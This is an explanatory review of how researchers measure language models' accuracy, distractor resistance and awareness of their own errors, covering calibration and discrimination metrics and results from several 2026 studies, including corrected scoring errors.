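# Answering correctly and knowing when one is wrong: dissociations in language models

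## Three abilities and how each is measured

A language model that answers most questions correctly may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Researchers treat answering and self-checking as separate abilities, and measure self-checking mostly with methods from the psychology of metacognition, the study of how people monitor and control their own thinking. A third ability is ignoring misleading material in a question. The three could rise and fall together, but testing whether they do is difficult, partly because the most common measure of a model's confidence does not measure error detection.

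Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered most questions correctly in one test, but its stated confidence was almost no help in finding its errors. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave each of 33 models up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemma 3 27B got about 79% of its 1,497 scored questions right. It gave all 321 of its wrong answers a confidence of 70 or more. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 56.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

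### The three abilities

Task accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. A program can count correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but for open-ended questions a person or program must judge whether each answer matches the reference. Mistakes in that judgment carry over into every measure of self-checking. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found that an automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it failed to recognize them inside longer sentences.

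A distractor is irrelevant or misleading material in the input that pulls towards a wrong answer: a needless number in an arithmetic problem, say, or a passage that primes the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence. (Test designers also use the word for the wrong choices in a multiple-choice question. "Wrong options" is the clearer name for those.) Resistance to distractors is how well task accuracy holds up when such material is present, so the natural measure is a difference on the same questions:

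distractor cost = accuracy without the distractor − accuracy with it

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 items in six areas, including a 60-item test of attention under competing cues. DeepSeek-R1 got all 60 right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 85%. These overall scores mix resistance to the cues with plain ability. Separating the two would require subtracting each model's score from its score on the same items without the competing cues.

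Error awareness is how well a model's own judgements separate its wrong answers from its right ones. The judgement may be a verbal confidence, meaning a number or phrase the model gives when asked. It may be a token probability, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer while producing them, which researchers usually average on a log scale over the length of the answer. Or it may be a choice. In the *Battery* the model first answers and then has to keep or withdraw the answer, which gives

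withdrawal difference = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a difference of 39 percentage points over five of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers, right or wrong, and its difference was −1. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers on each of the five tasks, although nearly all its answers on four of them were right. Keeping every answer or withdrawing every answer pushes the difference towards zero, which is appropriate because neither helps anyone find the errors. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because Cacioli has since reported a scoring error in an analysis of the battery's data.

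All 20 models also took the MMLU test. How well their choices separated right from wrong answers on the battery did not predict how well their verbal confidence did so on MMLU (rank correlation 0.00). DeepSeek-R1, which did very poorly at choosing which answers to withdraw, gave its right MMLU answers higher confidence than its wrong ones 77% of the time. Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite pattern, as its keep-or-withdraw choices on the battery passed a validity check that its MMLU confidence failed. The opening case therefore shows that Gemma's verbal confidence on MMLU hardly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but not that the model has no information about its errors. Because the two tests differed in both their questions and their way of asking, the comparison cannot show which is responsible for the different results.

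Judgements also differ in whether they come before or after the answer. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, called the first kind prospective and the second retrospective, such as confidence in something one has just recalled. Even people's prospective judgements about the same material (how hard it will be to learn, how well they have learned it, whether they know something they cannot currently recall) do not correlate highly with one another.

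For models, the *Battery* tests prospective judgement by offering a choice before each answer. The model can answer directly for full credit if right and none if wrong, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. The hint is never worth more than 0.5, so answering directly is the best choice whenever the model's chance of being right is above one half. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly on 98.6% of items, and Cacioli reads this as good monitoring without regulation. But Sonnet also earned 91% of the available credit, so answering directly was the best choice on most items. Gemma 3 27B answered directly only 36% of the time and had a modest withdrawal difference of 11 points. Its low rate of direct answers might reflect good foresight, or a habit of seeking help on easy and hard items alike. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the withdrawal difference and the rate of direct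 answers was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.57. That interval is compatible with no relation and with a fairly strong one.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, whatever the average confidence. Discrimination is the measure of error awareness. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the extreme example of a respondent who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one, and so has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration.

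The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the N answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width. For each group b, with n(b) answers, compare the average confidence conf(b) with the share correct acc(b), and add up the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The best possible ECE is zero. Models use few distinct confidence values, so a couple of groups tend to determine most of the result. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions from three benchmarks and was right on 79% of those. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is 0.21. Multiplied by the group's 0.684 share of the questions, it contributes about 0.14, which is nearly all of the model's ECE of 0.15.

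The Brier score takes the squared gap answer by answer. With f for the confidence and o for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong),

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

and lower is better. As Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain, it breaks into parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is a(1 − a), so it depends only on overall accuracy, a. C, the calibration part, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. R, called resolution, is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. It is large when confidence sorts right and wrong answers into different groups. A Brier score is hard to interpret without its parts because it combines calibration and resolution.

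The standard measure of discrimination alone is AUROC, the figure behind the 56.5% for Gemma:

AUROC = P(higher confidence on the right answer) + ½ × P(equal confidence)

for one right and one wrong answer drawn at random. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that one draws by setting a confidence threshold, plotting the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, and repeating for every threshold. Papers often write "type-2 AUROC" or AUROC2 to mark that the thing to detect is the correctness of one's own answer.

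Accurate models make few errors, so estimates of their AUROC can be imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 made eight errors on the 250 humanities questions in the *Atlas*. Its AUROC there is 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.94.

### Why a better-calibrated model can be less useful

Cacioli uses two invented models to show the problem with using ECE to measure error awareness. Model A is right on 90% of questions and always states 90% confidence. Model B is right on 80% of questions, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

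| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Confidence when right | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.074 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

All of A's answers fall in one group, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.90, so its ECE is zero, the best possible score. B's answers fall in two groups. The 80% with confidence 0.95 are all right, a gap of 0.05, and the 20% with confidence 0.60 are all wrong, a gap of 0.60. B's ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, which is poor by this measure.

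Suppose someone has to act on 100 answers from each. With B, they check the 20 answers at 60% confidence, correct the wrong ones, and end up with 100 right answers. With A, they know that about ten answers are wrong but not which ones, so they must check all 100 or accept the errors. ECE doesn't measure this difference because it compares average confidence with accuracy within groups of answers, so a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer gets a perfect score.

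B's fault is also the easier one to repair. A user who has seen a sample of marked answers can read 0.95 as "right" and 0.60 as "wrong", and B's ECE drops to zero without any change to the model. No relabelling of A's single number will create a distinction that was never in it. The Brier score does put B slightly ahead, 0.074 against 0.09, since B's resolution outweighs its poor calibration and lower accuracy, but the margin is thin for such a large practical difference. (If nobody will ever check or discard an answer, A is the better model, simply because it is right more often.)

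Real models are rarely such extreme cases, and one model can be better than another at both calibration and discrimination. In Dai and Wang's data, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar accuracy (81% and 78%), but GPT-5.2 had a better ECE (0.08 against 0.15) and a better AUROC (0.88 against 0.79).

### Sensitivity, bias and the link to accuracy

Signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments on perception, makes a similar split within task accuracy. Take a task with two answers, such as judging whether a claim is true. The hit rate H is the share of true claims that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false claims that get a "yes". The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

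d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The sensitivity d′ measures how well the respondent tells true from false. The criterion c measures bias and is negative for a respondent who leans towards "yes" and positive for one who leans towards "no". A model with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 has a d′ of 2 and no bias. A model with H = 0.93 and F = 0.31 also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is −0.5, so it tells true from false equally well but is more inclined to say "yes".

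Some researchers apply the same formulas to judgments of one's own answers. The response is then "yes, my answer was correct," so accepting a wrong answer counts as a false alarm. Fleming and Lau advise against relying on this version of d′. The formula assumes two normal curves of equal width, and if that assumption holds for the original task, it cannot also hold for telling right answers from wrong ones.

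The theory also predicts how accuracy relates to error awareness. Suppose a respondent answers "yes" when its internal evidence exceeds the criterion, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the criterion. Strong evidence then produces few errors, and they fall close to the criterion, where confidence is low. With no evidence, correct answers are lucky guesses, and confidence doesn't distinguish them from errors. For an unbiased respondent who uses the evidence perfectly, the equal-width model gives an AUROC of about 0.66 at 69% accuracy, 0.80 at 84% and 0.90 at 93%.

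So confidence based on the same evidence as the answer should improve as accuracy improves. At Gemma 3 27B's accuracy of 79%, the same calculation gives about 0.75, compared with the observed 0.565. The estimate is rough because the calculation assumes two answer options and MMLU has four, but the gap is large.

It follows that a difference in AUROC between two models may be nothing more than a difference in how well they do the task. Meta-d′ is the standard correction. The calculation runs backwards from the confidence ratings: how large would d′ have to be for an ideal observer to produce ratings that separate right from wrong this well? Because the answer comes in the same units as d′, one can divide:

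metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means that they use 70% of it.

Servajean and Servajean show that the correction can change conclusions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether it is missing a "the". Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task. AUROC closely followed d′ across the nine combinations of model and task (rank correlation 0.9). GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks but its efficiency did not, so the apparent change in error awareness came from differences in task difficulty. Mistral Medium was more efficient on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek was on the sentiment task, but had a lower AUROC. Efficiency ranged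 from about 0.65 to 0.90, which is good but below ideal.

Meta-d′ needs a task with two alternatives, and most uses of language models do not have that form. A question such as who wrote a certain novel has no pair of stimuli to tell apart, so there is no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′ to divide by. One can still compute the ratio by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli. But Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio is near 1 by construction, however well the model recognizes its errors. Cacioli published such ratios in an earlier version of the paper and later withdrew them.

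The objection also applies to Dai and Wang, who compute both quantities from the shares of right and wrong answers above a confidence threshold. It casts doubt on their efficiency ratios but not on their AUROC and ECE figures. In their review *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) likewise note that signal-detection measures do not extend easily to open-ended text.

One substitute comes from information theory. It asks what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct disappears once one knows the confidence:

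normalised information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. Model A scores 0 and model B scores 1. The measure works for any format, but it does not compare the model with an ideal observer of the same ability as meta-d′ does, and in Cacioli's study of four models it ranked them exactly as AUROC did. For open-ended questions there is at present no agreed way to take task difficulty out of a measure of error awareness. Even on two-choice tasks, recent work in psychology disputes whether the meta-d′ ratio is fully independent of performance and bias.

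### What counts as a dissociation

A dissociation is a case in which one ability changes or differs while another does not, or moves the opposite way. It is informative because of the prediction above. If confidence draws on the same evidence as the answer and loses nothing, accuracy and discrimination should move together. Where they separate, either information goes missing between the answer and the judgement, or the judgement draws on something else. (Psychologists call confidence taken straight from the answer's own evidence first-order, and confidence that involves a further assessment second-order.)

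Two models in the *Atlas* show a single dissociation. GPT-5.4 and GPT-oss-20B, an open model from the same company, had nearly the same accuracy, 89.5% and 88.1%, but their AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.79. Each made over 150 errors, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap in AUROC. A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate abilities, however, because one measure may be less sensitive than the other or close to its maximum. A double dissociation adds the reverse case, a difference in accuracy with no difference in error awareness, which makes an insensitive measure a much less likely explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 comes close to providing this case, since its accuracy of 94.7% was well above GPT-oss-20B's but its AUROC of 0.80 was almost identical. The comparison is imperfect because AUROC doesn't adjust for the difference in accuracy.

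Models also differ in size, training data and how they use a confidence scale, and any of these could produce the pattern. Comparisons within one model are cleaner because the researcher changes only one thing. For example, Cacioli raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random. Accuracy fell in all four models, but the information in their token probabilities hardly changed in three of them.

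Psychologists have been making this kind of comparison for longer. Nelson and Narens described thinking as having an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of how the task is going. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta-level, and control passes instructions back. They held that monitoring is logically independent of control. Either monitoring or control can fail. In one experiment they report, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49% of the items.

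Fleming et al. (2010), in *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure*, set out to separate self-judgement from performance. Thirty-two people judged which of two brief displays contained a patch of higher contrast, then rated their confidence from one to six. The experimenters adjusted the contrast for each person so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. The main finding is that introspective accuracy, an area measure related to AUROC, still ranged from 0.55 to 0.75. It was fairly stable within each person (the two halves of the data correlated at 0.69) and correlated with grey matter volume in the right anterior prefrontal cortex. It did not correlate significantly with performance (r = −0.21), but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the design had removed most of the differences in performance.

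Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found that people who judged their own performance accurately on one visual task tended to do so on another, although their performance on the two tasks did not correlate. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, describe an intervention that produced a single dissociation within the same people. Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex lowered their meta-d′ without impairing their task performance.

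With models, researchers can also follow individual questions from one version to the next, which helps them avoid misreading a change in an average. Gemma 4 31B, the successor to the model in the opening case, has an AUROC of 0.77 on the same MMLU questions, up from 0.565. Most of the improvement came from making fewer confident mistakes rather than from doubting its errors more. Cacioli went back to the 321 questions that Gemma 3 27B had got wrong with high confidence and found that Gemma 4 answered 83% of them correctly. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3's, and on 32 questions that it newly got wrong, its average confidence was 91.

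## Whether more accurate models are better at spotting their own errors

Gemma 4 31B answers more MMLU questions correctly than Gemma 3 27B, and its confidence is also a better guide to which answers are right. The two improvements usually go together. Across the 33 models that Cacioli tested on MMLU, accuracy and AUROC have a rank correlation of about 0.77, calculated from the published error counts. But much of this correlation comes from weak models whose confidence is nearly useless. Among the 18 models with more than 90% accuracy, the correlation is about 0.39, which could be due to chance with so few models.

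Two other studies from 2026, both by Cacioli, originally reported the reverse, that more accurate models tend to be worse at recognizing their errors. Cacioli has since withdrawn the finding in one. The evidence in the other is limited because accurate models make so few errors.

### Thirty-three models on one exam

The table gives 13 of the 33 models in order of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC |
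|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 917 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.9% | 594 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 65.3% | 520 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 389 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.6% | 321 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81.9% | 245 | 0.65 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 88.1% | 179 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.5% | 157 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.6% | 126 | 0.77 |
| GLM-5 | 94.1% | 35 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.3% | 86 | 0.71 |
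| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1% | 74 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 73 | 0.73 |

(GLM-5 has few errors partly because its run stopped after 598 questions.)

Making a model bigger raises its accuracy much more reliably than its error awareness. The four Gemma 3 models range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Accuracy doubles from the smallest to the largest, but AUROC rises only from 0.50 to 0.57. GPT-5.4 is nearly eight points more accurate than GPT-5.4 mini but has the same AUROC.

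The positive correlation over all 33 models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because confidence should become a better guide as accuracy rises even if self-monitoring does not improve. The equal-width calculation from the previous section gives an AUROC of about 0.86 at 90% accuracy and 0.92 at 95%. The 18 most accurate models all fall short, with scores between 0.66 and 0.81. Gemini 3 Flash falls short by about 0.19, roughly as much as the far less accurate Gemma 3 27B. By this standard, Gemini 3 Flash is no better at monitoring itself than Gemma 3 27B, and its higher AUROC reflects only its higher accuracy.

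The calculation is only rough for four-option questions, and some of the shortfall may come from how models use the confidence scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, reports that the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. Many right and wrong answers therefore tie on confidence, and a tie counts only half in AUROC. Mistakes in the answer key would also distort scores more at the top of the table, where models make few errors. If a model has only 74 errors and the key is wrong on a handful of them, the model had no reason to doubt those answers.

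In the same data, 24 of the 33 models gave a confidence of 50 or more for at least 95% of their wrong answers. A system that rejected answers below 50 would therefore catch at most 5% of these models' errors. Between 90 and 95, where the models' answers are more spread out, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 28 or 29 of the 33 models.

The differences in AUROC between models are mostly real. When Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves, the models' AUROCs on the two halves correlated at 0.87. Twenty of the models also answered a separate sample of 500 MMLU questions that had little overlap with the first, and their AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88. But these correlations cover the full range from Gemma 3 1B to Opus 4.6, and the figures for individual accurate models are less stable. GLM-5 took the test again three months later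 with the same prompt and settings. It got the same result, right or wrong, on 98.5% of the 598 questions that both runs cover, yet its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76. That change is about as large as most of the differences among the top 18 models.

On MMLU, an individual model does not seem to judge its answers better in the subjects it knows best. Cacioli grouped the questions into six areas. Applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine had the lowest average accuracy, 83%, but the highest average AUROC, 0.75. Humanities had the highest accuracy, 92%, and an AUROC of 0.69. Within models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the six areas was 0.01. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because a typical model made only about 20 errors in each area and its pattern across the areas was barely reproducible. Such noise pushes a correlation towards zero even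 if the two are related. The result still counts against the simple idea that a model's confidence is informative wherever the model is knowledgeable.

Error awareness can also improve with little change in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 was about half a point more accurate than Opus 4.1 (94.7% against 94.3%), but its AUROC was 0.80 against 0.71. Opus 4.1 had given 80 wrong answers with a confidence of 70 or more. Opus 4.5 still got 65% of those questions wrong, but its average confidence on them was about eight points lower. It had become less confident in errors it was still making, whereas Gemma 4 had mostly stopped making them. Selecting a model's most confident mistakes makes some drop in its successor's confidence likely. However, the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 finds no drop, which suggests that most of the earlier change was real.

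### Why the inverted ranking is doubtful

The keep-or-withdraw battery at first seemed to give a very different result. The 20 models had to keep or withdraw each answer, and also bet on it or decline the bet. The original analysis described three profiles: models that kept nearly every answer (five models), models that withdrew nearly every answer, and models that withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones (eight models). The boundaries were somewhat arbitrary, since moving the thresholds by five points would have changed the profile of nine or ten models.

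The original analysis also described the rankings by accuracy and by withdrawal difference as largely inverted. GLM-5 came first in accuracy and ninth in withdrawal difference, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth in accuracy and second in withdrawal difference. These examples are less striking than they sound, since ninth out of 20 is slightly above the middle. The same analysis found a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the average withdrawal difference. With 20 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with a moderate inverse relationship, no relationship, or a fairly strong positive one.

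A bigger problem is that some of the scores depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a withdrawal difference of +93.0 points on the task testing executive function, which covers skills such as overriding a tempting first response. It got 97.7% of the 88 items right, so it made two errors. A difference of +93.0 would result from withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones. Had it kept one of the two wrong answers, the difference would have been +43, and its average over five equally weighted tasks would have fallen from 39 to 29. Each model took the battery only once, so we can't tell how often a score would change this much.

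The errors that an accurate model still makes may also be unusually hard to notice. The learning task had six items designed to mislead, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, and kept and bet on every answer. Because so many models disagreed with the answer key on these items, the key may need rechecking. The six items make up a quarter of the errors of a model with 24 errors, but only 7% of the errors of a model with 87. A model could therefore fall in the ranking because it had stopped making the mistakes that are easy to notice.

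DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of the 72 items in one of the six tasks, which asked for free-text answers. Cacioli explains that the software logged these declines as answers that R1 had kept and bet on, and the grader marked them wrong. This scoring error made R1 appear more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The grader also rejected correct answers written in a different notation from the key, such as (1+√5)/2 for "golden ratio". These made up 83 of the 168 answers it marked wrong.

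Cacioli therefore dropped the free-text task and reanalysed the other 452 items. R1 made only six errors on these, replacing GLM-5 as the most accurate model. R1 withdrew all six wrong answers, but it also withdrew nearly all its right ones, and six errors are too few to show whether it was more likely to withdraw an answer when it was wrong.

In the new analysis, 15 of the 20 models withdrew wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. The five that did not were R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and GPT-5.4 nano. All of these except GPT-5.4 nano got at least 94% of the items right, compared with a median of about 92%. This looks like the inversion again, but at least part of the reason is that these four models made few errors. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, made 22 errors and withdrew wrong answers 6 points more often than right ones, with a 95% interval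 from −1 to 25, which is consistent with either no error awareness or a fair amount of it.

The same paper shows how large this effect can be by simulating a model with limited error awareness, which keeps 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones. On 500 items, the model passes the test for tracking correctness 99% of the time when it makes 150 errors but only 77% of the time when it makes 40, although its self-monitoring is the same. Showing that a model almost never doubts its errors takes even more data. Even if a model keeps every wrong answer, it must make at least 35 errors before one can conclude that it would keep more than 90% of them in general. Half of the 20 models made fewer than 35. When Cacioli repeated the test on random halves of the items, only six models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

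The battery's attention task illustrates a similar difficulty with the third ability, resistance to distractors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% on that task, making nine errors. It made 24 errors across all 452 items, so its accuracy on the other tasks was about 96%, and the competing cues seem to have caused it particular trouble. It kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, including at least eight of the nine on the attention task, so the cues that misled it apparently did not lower its confidence. R1 made no errors on the attention task and so had none to detect. These two cases cannot show whether resistance to distractors and error detection improve together. A correlation across all 20 models would also be hard to interpret, because a model that resists the cues well has few wrong attention answers to withdraw.

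How a model is asked about its errors matters at least as much as how accurate it is. Qwen3 Next 80B comes in an ordinary version and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering. On MMLU, the thinking version was more accurate (93% against 86%) and its verbal confidence had a higher AUROC (0.75 against 0.64). On the battery, its withdrawal difference was 3 points, against 21.5 for the ordinary version. The thinking version is therefore better at spotting its errors when asked for a confidence number, but apparently worse when asked whether it would take the answer back. The battery figure rests on 27 errors, and the thinking version kept 26 of them.

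### How a faulty scorer produced an inverse relationship

The original analysis of the battery cited another study as independent support for the inversion. In that study, Cacioli asked four open models 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions people had typed into a search engine. Each model answered every question at seven temperature settings, for 224,000 answers in all. Cacioli measured confidence by token probability and error awareness by normalised information (the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes).

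Earlier versions of the paper reported that, on the trivia questions, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was, without exception. The July 2026 version withdraws this result because the automatic grader had missed many correct answers inside longer sentences. The table gives the trivia results under the old and new grading.

| Model | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, new | Information, old | Information, new |
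|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base model) | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral, the wordiest of the four models, had lost the most marks under the old marking. The new marking raises its accuracy by 13 points, but its confidence then carries more than a third less information about whether its answers are correct. This is probably because Mistral's long correct answers tended to have low token probabilities, so marking them wrong had made low confidence look like a better sign of error than it was.

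With the new marking, the rank correlation between accuracy and information is −0.80 on the trivia questions and 0.00 on the search questions. With only four models, a rank correlation at least as far from zero as −0.80, in either direction, would occur by chance a third of the time. Cacioli now concludes only that accuracy does not predict which models have informative confidence. Gemma 2 had the least informative confidence on the trivia questions under both markings, but Mistral's figure is lower on the search questions (0.085 against 0.108).

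The new marking accepts an answer if it contains one of the listed answers as a run of consecutive words, which raises agreement with human markers from 76% to 86%. But people judged 18% of the answers it still rejects to be correct, and this rate is up to 2.4 times as high for some models as for others, so the order could change again. The models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently.

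Models with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in how well their confidence indicates whether they are right. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral score within three points of each other on the trivia questions, but Llama's confidence carries about a quarter more information than Mistral's about whether its answer is right.

### Smaller tests of recent models

Three smaller tests also measure accuracy and self-assessment separately. None of them settles the question, but their weaknesses are worth knowing because many evaluations share them.

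*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compares five GPT models on 108 forced-choice medical questions each. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano were equally accurate (94.4%), with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.87 respectively. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate (96.3%) but had a lower AUROC (0.79). GPT-5 nano had the lowest accuracy (71.3%) and the lowest AUROC (0.64).

The three most accurate of these four models offer only weak evidence that a small gain in accuracy can come with a loss of error awareness, because GPT-4.1 mini made only four errors. AUROC is an average over the errors, so each of the four accounts for a quarter of its score, and a change in how doubtful the model was about one answer could reverse the order. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano made six errors each. The fifth model, GPT-5.5, has no AUROC, presumably because it got every question right. A test that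 is too easy for a model cannot measure the model's error awareness, and this will happen more often as models improve unless the questions get harder.

In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) gave eight models several short tests of confidence, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on one and worst on another. In the first, models answered 24 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. The score depended on how well these ratings correlated with correctness, and Flash scored 88 out of 100. The second had 12 factual questions and a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Flash scored 41. It rated its confidence at 100 on eleven questions and 95 on the twelfth, but the grading program marked four of its answers wrong.

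The 47-point gap somewhat overstates the difference. One of the four "wrong" answers named the right Nobel laureates and was marked wrong only because Flash included a middle initial. The second test also deducts up to 30 points from models whose confidence hardly varies. Oliveira still found a gap of 30 to 56 points with other thresholds for the deduction, but samples of 24 and 12 questions are very small. On MMLU, with over 1,300 questions, Flash's AUROC was 0.73, close to the middle of the 33 models. Across the eight models in the *Probe*, the rank correlation between the overall score and MMLU accuracy was 0.64, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few models.

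Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion with a much larger benchmark, *AwarenessBench*. They tested 18 models, most from 2025, on 15 skills grouped under metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. More advanced models generally did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 66.1 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.2 and GPT-5 Thinking with 63.6. But the overall score includes skills such as planning and understanding what other people believe, so a model can rise in the ranking without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

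Two of the 15 skills are closer to error awareness. Both use hard questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. For one, the score is 1 − ECE, so it measures calibration rather than error awareness. For the other, the model first answers a question and then says whether it thinks it knows how to solve it:

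knowledge-boundary score = (right and "yes" + wrong and "no") / all answers

This score can be high without any error awareness. A model scores 0.90 if it is right on 90% of the questions and always says "yes", or if it is right on only 10% and always says "no", although in neither case can it tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Always saying "no" works well on very hard questions, so a weak model that usually says "no" could beat a stronger model that sometimes recognizes its errors. Li and colleagues conclude that awareness is a distinct capability, which better reasoning does not necessarily improve. That may be true, but these two scores cannot establish it for error awareness, because both depend heavily on accuracy and on how confident a model is overall. Reporting AUROC or the withdrawal difference on the same answers would help.

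### Changing accuracy within one model

Changing the conditions for a single model avoids most of the problems of comparing different ones, although it brings some of its own.

Raising the temperature causes a model to make mistakes without removing any of its knowledge. In the four-model study, Cacioli compared temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose, but the information in the token probabilities varied by 0.009 for Mistral, 0.016 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.027 for Gemma 2. It varied by 0.103 for the base version of Llama 3 8B, whose confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

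For Mistral and Llama 3 8B Instruct, this is a fairly clear dissociation. The result for Gemma 2 is less clear, because its confidence carried little information (0.151 at a temperature of 1.0) and a range of 0.027 is nearly a fifth of that. A natural explanation for the base model's result is that when a model knows the answer but happens to pick an unlikely word, the error has a low token probability almost by definition, and so is easy to detect. More such errors would make confidence more informative. It is less obvious why this did not happen in the other three models. The experiment concerns only token probabilities, so it does not show how the models would have answered if asked how sure they were.

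The other example shows the opposite pattern, with performance improving while confidence gets worse. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models could remember which words they had produced themselves. In the shorter version, a model first worked through ten word pairs. The user supplied both words in five pairs, and the model had to come up with the second word in the other five. The model then answered ten questions about where the second word had come from, and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. In some runs, the model received feedback after each response on whether it was right. Each model completed 200 runs per condition.

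Without feedback, most of the models were close to guessing. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01, which rose to 2.28 with feedback. But its AUROC with feedback was 0.34, below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means it tended to be more confident when wrong than when right.

Ranjan and colleagues note that the low AUROC reflects differences in confidence between the two kinds of word. It therefore doesn't mean that feedback destroyed the model's ability to identify doubtful answers. Among words that the user had supplied, Llama's confidence tracked its accuracy better with feedback than without.

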